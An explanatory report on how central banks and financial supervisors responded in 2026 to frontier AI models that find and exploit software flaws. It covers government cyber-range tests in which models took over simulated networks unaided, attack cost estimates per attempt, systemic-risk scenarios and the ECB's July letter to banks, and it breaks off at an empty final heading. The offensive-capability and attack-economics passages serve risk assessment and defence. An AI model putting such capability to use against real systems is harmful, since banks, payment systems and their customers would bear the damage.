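# Financial supervisors and the cyber risk from frontier AI

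## Financial supervisors and how frontier AI reached them

Financial supervisors are public authorities that check whether banks, insurers, markets and payment systems operate safely. Since April 2026 they have had to deal with a risk from outside finance. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can now find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Banks run on software, much of it old and much of it also used by other banks. Supervisors can order banks to address this risk, but they have almost no authority over the companies that build the models.

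### The authorities and their powers

A central bank issues a country's money, sets interest rates and usually runs or oversees the system through which banks pay one another. A prudential supervisor works to keep individual firms sound. It checks that a bank has enough capital to absorb losses, enough cash to meet withdrawals and proper control of its computer systems. It can send in examiners, demand documents, order a bank to fix a weakness or hold more capital and, as a last resort, revoke its licence. In many countries one institution does both jobs. The Bank of England supervises British banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority, and the US Federal Reserve supervises banks alongside two other federal agencies.

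In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) is both the central bank and a banking supervisor, and it keeps the two roles separate. Its supervision arm directly supervises the largest banking groups, a little over a hundred, and leaves smaller banks mostly to national authorities. Its remit already includes cyber risk, which is one reason IEP Bocconi's *AI’s Cyber Threat Demands a European Response* favours European checks on banks over purely national ones.

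Other bodies can only advise. The EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) after the 2008 financial crisis to look for dangers to the whole financial system that a supervisor studying one bank at a time might miss. The ESRB does not supervise firms, and it cannot fine or compel anyone. It publishes warnings and recommendations, and the authorities that receive a recommendation must either follow it or explain why they have not.

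The Financial Stability Board (FSB) does similar work worldwide. The G20 group of large economies created it after the same crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The FSB describes itself as a coordinating body with no treaty behind it, and its policies have no legal force. Its members do promise to adopt agreed standards at home, and its charter requires them to undergo periodic peer reviews. FSB recommendations therefore carry some weight, but only a national or European authority can make them binding on a bank. Andrew Bailey, who writes to finance ministers as chair of the FSB, is also governor of the Bank of England, which can give orders to British banks.

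The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which reviews the economies of its member countries and lends to those in trouble, has no power over individual banks either.

### Flaws, patches and a bank's payments

A bank's payment system can illustrate most of the vocabulary of cyber risk. The system consists of the programs and servers that accept a customer's instruction, check the balance and send the money to another bank. A vulnerability is a flaw in any of that software. For example, the servers' operating system might mishandle a certain kind of incoming message. The flaw does no harm by itself and may remain for years. An exploit is a working way to abuse it, in this case a message that crashes the server or lets an intruder in. Finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate tasks, and the second has traditionally required scarce skill.

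A patch is the software change that removes the flaw. The software's maker writes it, but the bank has to install it and will usually want to test first that payments still go through. Until the patch is installed, attackers can exploit the flaw, and they may already have learned where to look from the published patch. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so there is no patch to install. The bank can only make the payment servers harder to reach and prepare for a break-in.

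That preparation is part of operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep its important services running, or restore them in time, when systems fail or are attacked. For the payment system, it means having backup servers, clean copies of the data, a way to make urgent payments by hand, and staff who have practised using them. Some supervisors also ask a firm to state its impact tolerance, the longest disruption to an important service that it can accept. For example, a bank might decide that its customers could go without payments for one day but not three.

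A failure in one bank's payment system can quickly harm other banks. Banks that expected money from it that afternoon have to find it elsewhere, and if they run the same software, they may be facing the same attack. Authorities responsible for financial stability, the ability of the whole system to keep providing payments and credit under shock, worry more about this spread than about the loss at any single bank.

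### Cyber risk before 2026

Financial supervisors were working on cyber risk long before Mythos. In February 2016 thieves tried to take $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending false payment instructions over Swift, the messaging network for international transfers. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) puts the loss at about $81 million, of which only $15 million was recovered. That same year, two international committees of central banks and market regulators issued cyber guidance for financial market infrastructures, the shared systems that firms use to pay, clear or settle transactions. The FSB published guidance on responding to and recovering from cyber incidents in 2020. In 2021 the Basel Committee, which sets global standards for bank supervision, told banks to identify their critical operations and map what those operations depend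 on. In November 2023 a ransomware attack on the Chinese bank ICBC disrupted the settlement of more than $9 billion of Treasury-backed assets. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike knocked out computers around the world, with no attacker involved. By then the IMF had warned that a cyberattack could leave a bank short of funding or even insolvent, and that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled since 2017 (World Economic Forum, *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns*, 2024).

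AI came into this work gradually. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) advises the finance ministers and central bank governors of seven large economies. In October 2025, six months before Mythos, it listed automated exploit development among the ways AI could help attackers. The group set no expectations for banks, and it mostly advised authorities to build up their own knowledge and keep in touch with technology firms.

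### The events of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to selected organisations, for defensive work, and declined to release it generally. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that companies use to run firewalls. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. A bank with such a firewall in front of its payment servers could have had that flaw for years without any way of knowing.

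These were a developer's findings about its own product. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that critics have accused Anthropic of playing up the danger to draw attention to the product. Some outside support came within about a week, when two British ministers wrote in an open letter to businesses on 15 April that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offense" than any model the government's AI Security Institute had tested before (Insurance Journal, *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model*, 2026).

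On the day of Anthropic's announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury in Washington. They invited the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, and Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of them were already in town for an industry meeting. *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas, 2026) gives the same day and place, citing Reuters' own sources. Rodríguez Fernández dates the meeting to 7–8 April, but both news agencies place it on the Tuesday. The details come from anonymous sources, but Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, confirmed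 on television that the meeting took place, as reported in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

According to these accounts, Bessent and Powell warned the banks but gave no orders. They wanted to be sure that the banks knew of the risk and were taking precautions. Anthropic had already been discussing the model with US officials, which helps explain how the two could act on the day of the announcement. Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to limit the release until officials "have figured everything out". Anthropic gave a different reason in its announcement, saying it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Neither account describes a bank regulator deciding whether the model should go on sale.

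Other authorities followed within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April. On 12 April the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, told a television interviewer that the world lacked the ability to protect the international monetary system "against massive cyber risks". According to CBS News' *Full transcript* (2026), she also wanted the major central banks to work together, because a problem the United States had addressed at home could easily turn up elsewhere. At Columbia University in New York on 14 April, Bailey said that Anthropic might have found a way "to crack the whole cyber risk world open", and that central banks and regulators had to understand the implications quickly, according to The Star's *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026).

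Finance ministers and central bankers were in Washington that week for the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. They had expected to talk about war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated the discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head, expected cyber risk to be essential to the international agenda for the next few months. Christine Lagarde, president of the ECB, called Anthropic a responsible company but said of the wider problem, "I don't think there is a governance framework".

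The European response was quieter than the American one. ECB supervisors planned to ask banks about their preparations through their regular contacts and had not scheduled any special meeting with top management, a source told Reuters. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, which drafts detailed rules for EU banks, said his agency was still "contemplating what is the right answer" but was not starting from scratch. Some European regulators complained that they had not been kept informed, since most of them had no way to test the model and so could not judge how serious the threat was. Neither they nor most of the banks they were preparing to question had seen the model.

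### Mandates that stop at the bank

None of these bodies had expected to need a view on when an AI company should release a product. Governments gave them mandates over financial firms or the financial system, and their tools follow from those mandates. For instance, regulators make banks hold some capital against cyberattacks and other operational failures, as Bloomberg noted in its report on the Treasury meeting. No bank supervisor can require the same of a developer whose model an attacker might use.

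The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets European authorities oversee technology suppliers on which many financial firms depend. Michaud mentioned that his agency had been hiring cyber specialists for that work. Rodríguez Fernández places Anthropic, OpenAI and the largest cloud companies outside the direct authority of any banking regulator, which is too sweeping for the cloud companies. An AI developer could also come under DORA oversight if enough banks bought its models for important tasks, but only as a supplier to those banks. In April, officials were alarmed that somebody else would use a model to attack a bank, and that bank may have no contract with the developer.

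In June 2026 the US government restricted access to frontier models through export controls rather than financial supervision. Its directive led Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two later models for about three weeks, according to Crisanto and colleagues. The foreign banks and supervisors affected had no say in the decision.

In Washington, Bailey also asked when to write rules for the technology. He said that rules written too early may miss their target or distort its development, but that if authorities act too late "things can get out of control". In May the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief the FSB on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system. Rodríguez Fernández considers this the first arrangement of its kind. By early July the ESRB and the Bank of England had both issued reports on the risk, according to PYMNTS's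 *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). At the end of August Bailey told the G20 that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. His *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) asked authorities to support the safe release of models worldwide, which the FSB has no power to require.

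Researchers disagree about how much this limit matters. Crisanto and colleagues reviewed what financial authorities had done by September 2026 and found that the authorities were relying on existing rules for cyber security and resilience instead of writing new ones for AI. Crisanto and colleagues consider this approach largely right, because they think the foundations of cyber resilience are still sound and banks need to apply familiar measures much faster. Rodríguez Fernández calls the existing rules necessary but insufficient, and wants independent institutes to test any frontier model before its developer offers it to the most important banks. The two positions are partly compatible, since the first is mainly about what banks should do and the second also concerns developers.

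It is unclear whether supervisors' tools fill the gaps left by AI-specific rules or create new ones. There is a good case that they fill them. If a supervisor orders a bank to repair its payment system quickly, the repair makes the bank safer whichever model an attacker uses, and whether or not any law covers the model's developer. But the bank can bring the system down if it skips tests to meet the order, and the order does not protect firms outside the supervisor's authority.

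## Assessing the cyber risk that frontier AI adds to the financial system

Supervisors have to judge how much the new models have raised the risk before they can tell banks what to do. Most cannot test the models themselves, so they begin with evaluations that other bodies publish, which measure what a model can do on a practice network. A judgement about financial stability also depends on what an attack costs, who can get hold of a capable model, how a real bank differs from the practice network, and whether trouble at several banks at once would interrupt payments or credit. There is much better evidence about the models than about their likely effect on the financial system.

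### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the security design of its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, went through a review, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. AISI's earlier ranges contained flaws arranged in a chain, so there was always a route for a model to find.

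AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. Because 12 attempts are a small sample, the true success rate could be as low as about 78% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is still a very large change from a model that never succeeded.

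The test was easier than an attack on a bank in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that are meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The simulated company had no security team, whereas a large bank has staff who monitor its systems around the clock and may cut off an intruder within minutes of an alarm. The result therefore does not show how likely either model would be to break into a particular bank. But it does undermine the assumption that a carefully built network with no known vulnerabilities is safe from an automated attacker.

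A second evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, includes a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category.

Financial authorities wrote their main assessments in June and July 2026, using AISI's results from the spring. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), draws on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 95 narrow tasks in which a model must exploit a planted flaw to retrieve a hidden token. Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, passed 71.4%. The gap is too small to say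 which model was better, but GPT-5.5's score showed that the capability was not unique to Anthropic.

The other test, a range called The Last Ones, required a 32-step attack on a small company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Models released at the end of 2025 had managed about a third of the steps. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. AISI reported that it had also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

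AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had gained access to them. It cautioned that its test ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. Eight months later, two models were taking over a hardened network in every completed run. A supervisor who still relies on the July assessments is therefore using figures that understate what models can now do.

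Tests also become less useful once a model gets a perfect score, because they can't show whether another model is stronger. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note published in June, point out that Mythos Preview scored 100% on one standard benchmark. They warn that supervisors who rely on such scores, or on a developer's own certificates, may underestimate the models. Zero Energy now has the same problem, since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time.

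None of these tests used a bank's own software, and the IMF note gives reasons why such software could be more or less vulnerable to AI. Adrian and colleagues expect AI to make it easier to attack old and specialised programs written in languages that few human attackers know, and many banks still run such programs. But they also count AI's weaker performance against custom-built systems as a mitigating factor. Both could be true of the same bank, for instance if a model can read its old code easily but has not encountered the design of its payment system.

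### Attacks outside the laboratory

The real-world record was reassuring until the autumn. In September the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was already warning that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. But software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The clearest incidents came from security evaluations over the summer, when models from OpenAI and three other developers reached real-world systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

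On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months. Officials were still seeing far more vulnerabilities discovered than exploited. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

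Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. The attackers combined automated tools, originally built for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They used no new weaknesses, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). This is compatible with what officials had said at the start of the month. AI was making attacks on familiar weaknesses faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the surge in newly discovered flaws had not yet led to a similar surge in break-ins.

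On 1 December the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their risk. It advised them to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Counts of vulnerabilities are consistent with a change in spring 2026, but they are hard to interpret. Aldasoro and colleagues counted the flaws in the public catalogue with a severity score of at least nine out of ten. The average was about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. Monthly security fixes to Firefox rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that the catalogue also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. A published flaw may also be a success for defenders, because somebody found it and reported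 it.

Data on successful attacks are worse because attackers do not report what tools they used. Aldasoro and colleagues can therefore say that automated breaches became more common in 2025, but not how many involved AI. The IMF note cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to others, 65% less than the year before. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its figures predate Mythos.

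### The price of an attempt

Cost affects how many people might use a model's abilities. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text that models read and write and that developers charge for. This would cost $5,000–10,000 on Mythos Preview, depending on the mix of input tokens and more expensive output tokens. The same attack would be roughly 80% cheaper on Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 or GPT-5.5, and could cost $50–100 on the cheapest models, which include Grok and DeepSeek.

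An attacker with $100,000 to spend could therefore buy the following numbers of attempts.

| Model | Cost of one attempt | Attempts for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–10,000 | 10–20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.5 | about $1,000–2,000 | about 50–100 |
| Cheapest models, such as Grok or DeepSeek | $50–100 | 1,000–2,000 |

Not all of these attempts would succeed. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones three times in ten. At that rate, the budget would buy three to six takeovers of a small, undefended network, at roughly $17,000–33,000 each. A model that costs a hundredth as much per attempt would need to succeed only three times in a thousand to match that cost per takeover.

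A weaker model may not be able to take over a network even with many attempts. Repeated attempts help if failure is partly bad luck, but a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail at the same step every time. GLM-5.2, an open model that anyone can download and run, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A thousand cheap attempts with a weaker model could therefore all fail against a network that Mythos Preview would take over on its second or third try.

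Open models do catch up with earlier closed ones, though. On the same range, open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months. If that lag held, open models would have reached the level of the April version of Mythos Preview around November 2026, and would match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements do not show whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. Still, a supervisor who expects access restrictions to keep these abilities from criminals for several years is assuming a lag much longer than the seven months measured.

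The figure of 100 million tokens matches the limit that AISI set on each attempt in its spring tests, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A real attack on a bank could take far more tokens, or far fewer if the bank had left an easy way in. The December results suggest that the price has already fallen for strong models. Thesis9 gives a figure of $50 for GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, on a better-protected network. The same attacker could afford 2,000 attempts at that price, although a typical run probably cost more.

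The estimate leaves out several obstacles an attacker faces. The attacker must first get into the network, whereas The Last Ones begins with access already gained. People still have to choose a target, turn access into money and risk arrest. Developers can detect misuse and close accounts, which pushes criminals towards weaker open models or resold access. The estimate also omits the bank's defence costs. A bank must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in, and cheaper attacks may force the bank to spend more on computing just to detect them.

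The argument that frontier AI was too expensive to be worth an attacker's money was reasonable in April but had become hard to sustain by December. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) estimated that Mythos Preview cost $2,900–3,500 per successful takeover, against $1,750–2,625 for a human expert working 14 hours. AISI's estimate of 20 hours for a human would remove most of that difference, but the prices later used in the BIS paper would make the model several times more expensive than the human. Even in the spring, the sceptical case was weaker on scale, because skilled attackers are scarce and anyone with money can run many copies of a model at once.

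A hostile state can easily afford $10,000 per attempt and already employs experts, so it gains mainly speed and scale. The fall in price matters more for small criminal groups, which previously could not have run a complicated attack. More attackers can now harm a bank, and the new ones are probably more interested in money than in bringing down the financial system.

### How attacks on firms become a systemic event

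So far, a cyberattack on one bank has usually been a problem only for that bank. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) explains that this is because attacks rarely succeed and seldom overlap, and because a coordinated attack on many institutions takes a lot of time and money. Cheap automated attacks weaken each of these protections. The ESRB concludes that frontier AI models have caused a structural increase in systemic cyber risk in the EU, and that no fully effective framework exists for dealing with it.

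In the ESRB and IMF accounts, the risk begins with shared software. Banks use the same operating systems, cloud services and open-source components, so one flaw can expose many of them. Adrian and colleagues consider this the main danger. They worry less about new kinds of attack than about familiar ones that reach many institutions quickly, before the banks have installed a patch.

A shared flaw can make simultaneous outages much more likely without changing any single bank's risk. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given week. If the outages are independent, the chance that three or more banks have one in the same week is about one in 8,800. If all the outages would come from the same flaw, that chance is one in 100, and all ten banks would be affected. The average number of outages is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who examined each bank separately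 would see no difference.

More frequent attacks are dangerous even without a shared flaw. If each independent bank's weekly chance of failure rises from 1% to 2%, a week with three or more failures becomes between seven and eight times as likely. These probabilities are hypothetical because nobody has published real ones. The ESRB similarly distinguishes systematic risk, where many institutions suffer separate attacks, from systemic risk, where the combined harm impairs the financial system as a whole. A supervisor can say that frontier AI increases both the frequency and the overlap of attacks, but not by how much.

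Financial market infrastructures are a bottleneck because banks depend on the same few systems to settle what they owe one another. When one retail bank stops working, its customers can often use another, but they have far fewer alternatives when one of these shared systems stops. Adrian and colleagues cite the outage of the euro area's TARGET settlement services in February 2025 and the technical problem in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023. Both were operational failures rather than attacks, and they showed that such a failure in a central system can disrupt core markets. An attack might be harder to recover from than a technical fault, since the operator would have to confirm that the intruder had gone and that the records were still correct.

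Loss of confidence can then spread the damage to banks that nobody attacked. Customers who cannot reach their money, or who hear that others cannot, may move deposits to institutions they think are safer. The ESRB expects this even from temporary disruptions if they happen often enough. A bank with working computers and intact records may therefore still run short of cash. The IMF note adds that fake news and impersonation, which AI also makes easier to produce, could increase volatility in markets already under stress.

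The ECB followed on 16 November with Wendelborn (2026), *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, a special article in its half-yearly stability review. The article argues that AI can make attacks cheaper and faster while protection becomes more expensive. Even a bank with strong security faces risks from unequal access to advanced models and from its dependence on outside providers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). In the calculation above, good security at one bank lowers that bank's own chance of failure but does little to reduce the risk it shares with others.

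The ECB's figures also show that little of this has happened so far. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at an outside provider, and that malicious acts caused a relatively small share of the major ones. In November, Lagarde called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance. Past incidents are a poor guide to attackers who have only recently become capable, but they are a reason to treat statements like hers as judgements about what could happen rather than reports of damage already done.

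### The ESRB's three scenarios

The ESRB illustrates these mechanisms with three invented scenarios, in order of severity. It does not assign them probabilities or present them as forecasts.

In the mildest scenario, criminal groups use AI to steal from smaller banks, investment firms and crypto companies. Several crypto companies suffer catastrophic damage, some go bankrupt, and authorities have to wind up or restructure one bank. No important payment system fails, but customers of small banks move their money to larger ones or abroad. Rating agencies then downgrade smaller EU banks as a group, which raises their borrowing costs. Of the three scenarios, this is the closest to what the NCSC observed in the autumn, when criminals used cheap tools against organisations that had neglected basic protection. It also shows that the structure of the banking system could change without a successful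 attack on any of the largest banks.

In the second scenario, which involves espionage, a few states have the best models and use them to break into the systems of large European banks and of the authorities. Within three months they have established access to most of these systems. The banks notice anomalies but mostly dismiss them as noise, and the ECB and several national central banks remain convinced that nobody has broken in. Services keep running, so a supervisor who measures resilience by how quickly they recover would see nothing wrong. Over the years, however, foreign competitors learn the banks' plans and win business from them.

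In the most severe scenario, a hostile state tries to break the financial system. It obtains a frontier model and uses it to prepare attacks on payment, clearing and settlement systems, while intelligence services expect the state to attack other industries. When the state fears that others will discover it has the model, it launches all the attacks at once, together with a disinformation campaign, and leaks the model to criminals and activists so that they can join in. This severely damages the EU financial sector in the short and long term.

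The outcome of this last scenario depends heavily on the assumption that market infrastructures' backup arrangements cannot absorb a synchronised attack. The ESRB states this without testing it. The scenario is useful for deciding which backups to examine, but it is not evidence that they would fail. It also assumes that European institutions have no comparable models of their own, which may not be true by the time anyone tries such an attack.

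### Old weaknesses and new models

One objection to the assessment is that most intruders do not need a frontier model, because they use weak or stolen passwords or flaws that should have been patched long ago. On this view, supervisors risk worrying about undiscovered flaws in operating systems while banks leave these basic weaknesses unfixed.

Good evidence supports the factual part of the objection. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that AI-assisted attackers exploited in the autumn, and most of the models that reached real systems during the summer used basic methods. Adrian and colleagues note that the vast majority of attacks CrowdStrike detected involved no malicious software, because the intruders moved through authorised channels and trusted systems. Horne also said in November that the danger did not come from AI inventing new ways to attack.

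The models could still add considerable risk. Horne argued that organisations had tolerated their weaknesses for too long, and that attackers could now find and exploit them at a scale "that was once unimaginable". An unpatched server that no criminal had time to look for was fairly safe in 2024. If a criminal can have a model check thousands of organisations for a few dollars each, the same server is much less safe. Zero Energy raises a separate concern because the models got in even though the network had stronger controls and no planted flaw.

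The objection is more useful as advice about priorities. A bank that wants to reduce its risk this year will probably gain more from better passwords, fewer systems open to the internet and prompt patching than from searching for unknown flaws. These measures will help whichever model an attacker uses. Software that many banks share is different, because no single bank can remove a hidden flaw in another company's product, and one such flaw could cause very large losses.

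### Whether defenders gain in the long run

The ESRB expects these models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as it says happened with earlier technologies. Defenders can run the same model on their own code before attackers do, and once the software's maker fixes a flaw, nobody can exploit it in an updated system. Over two weeks, for example, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for errors in a test copy of their research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

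The argument works best if the number of serious flaws is limited and software makers remove them faster than programmers create new ones. The rise in Firefox fixes could be the start of such a clean-up, in which case the monthly number of fixes should eventually fall. Aldasoro and colleagues consider this an open question, because each new model may find kinds of flaw that the previous one missed. They also report that many schemes that pay independent researchers to find flaws are cutting their payouts, which could reduce one source of help for defenders just as they need it.

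Even if the optimistic view is right, nobody knows how long it will take to come true. The ESRB expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term. A bank has to keep its services running, test each change and wait for suppliers to act. Some of its old systems may be impossible to secure properly, and some of the open-source software it uses is maintained by volunteers with little time. Attackers have none of these constraints. Supervisors are responsible for the years before defenders catch up, when a bank benefits from the discovery of a flaw only after it has installed the fix.

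The gains will also reach some institutions later than others. The fixed costs of security tools and specialist staff weigh more heavily on small banks. Institutions in poorer countries often have less access to the best defensive models, even though they use much of the same software as everyone else. Attackers also learn from published patches, so better discovery of flaws can increase the danger to a slower bank until it patches its systems.

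## Telling banks what to do and checking their plans

A supervisor that accepts this assessment still has to decide how to instruct banks. It can give a speech, publish advice, write to chief executives or issue a binding order. The ECB wrote to chief executives and set a deadline for written plans. Authorities elsewhere asked for much the same measures, but some applied less pressure.

### The ECB's letter of July 2026

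On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the banks that the ECB supervises directly. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), came out the same day as a formal warning from the ESRB. Buch described the faster discovery and exploitation of software flaws as a lasting change that does not depend on any one AI model. In her view, it allows existing risks to do harm faster and on a larger scale, but creates no entirely new ones.

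Each bank had to assess what this meant for its own systems and write an action plan with concrete measures, resources, responsible people and completion dates. Banks had a little under four months, until 31 October, to send the plan to their Joint Supervisory Team, the group of ECB and national staff who supervise the bank throughout the year.

An annex lists six areas that the plan should cover. Four are for the short term:

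- protecting the systems that attackers can reach most easily, especially those exposed to the internet
- preparing to install more patches, more quickly
- watching more closely for intruders
- checking that budgets, staff, training and suppliers are adequate

The other two will take longer. Banks should replace outdated technology and add layers of defence, assuming that an attacker will get past the first. They should also improve how they recover from attacks and share information with one another. Buch also suggested that banks consider whether their lending policies still reflect the risk, presumably because a cyberattack can ruin a borrower too.

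The letter gives banks a lot of discretion. It sets no maximum time for installing a patch and does not require any bank to use AI in its defence. The annex lists specific actions only "for consideration", so a bank must address all six areas but can choose other ways of doing so. This flexibility makes sense because banks have very different systems, but it also makes it easier to submit a vague plan.

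Buch was firmer about old problems. She told banks to fix without delay the weaknesses that supervisors had already found in inspections, targeted reviews and a 2024 cyber stress test. This may be the most useful part of the letter, because supervisors can check whether banks have fixed these known weaknesses.

The ECB moved its annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 to free specialist staff. Banks use the questionnaire to report their IT risks and controls in a standard form. The ECB also offered to consider, case by case, postponing inspections and any repairs unrelated to the six areas. Delaying the questionnaire is reasonable if the people who fill it in would also fix the systems. But the ECB has to compare the plans without that year's standardised data, which would have helped it notice when a plan did not match a bank's own account of its weaknesses.

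### From a letter to a fine

The letter is not a legal order, and the ECB cannot fine a bank just for failing to meet Buch's expectations. But DORA already requires banks to manage their technology risks, and the ECB can use its own powers against a bank that does not.

First, the supervisory team discusses the plan with the bank and monitors its progress. If the team is not satisfied, the ECB can issue a decision requiring the bank to make a specific change by a specific date. Supervisors call this a qualitative measure and use it for technology problems. Operational risk was among the main areas for such measures in the 2025 annual review, whose results the ECB (2025) published that November. When it announced those results, the ECB (2025) also promised to follow up more closely on whether banks had made the repairs.

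The next step is to require extra capital. Each bank has its own requirement on top of the general minimum, which in the 2025 review averaged about 2.1% of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are). In the same review, six banks had separate add-ons for risky corporate lending, averaging 0.16 percentage points. An add-on of the same size for cyber weaknesses would require a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets to hold €160 million more capital. This would give shareholders a reason to want the weaknesses fixed, but it would not help the bank restart its payment system after an attack.

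The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) used this tool after criminals stole customer data from the health insurer Medibank in 2022. It made Medibank hold an extra A$250 million of capital while the company fixed its security weaknesses.

As a last resort, the ECB can fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover for some breaches of EU law. If a bank ignores a binding decision, the ECB can also charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. The ECB fined the Spanish bank Abanca about €3 million for knowingly reporting a 2019 cyber incident too late. In the United States, a federal bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million in 2020 for poor risk management before a large data breach. Both fines came after an incident, when the failure was easy to prove. It is harder to punish a bank for a plan that might turn out to be inadequate.

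The ECB's work on climate risk is the closest precedent for moving from expectations to penalties without waiting for a disaster. The ECB published its expectations in 2020, later set deadlines and issued binding decisions, and in November 2025 charged Abanca €187,650 for completing an assessment of its climate risks late. A process that takes five years would be of little use here, because open AI models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on AISI's tests. The ECB could move faster this time because DORA is already in force and many of the weaknesses are already documented.

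### The plans and the 2026 review

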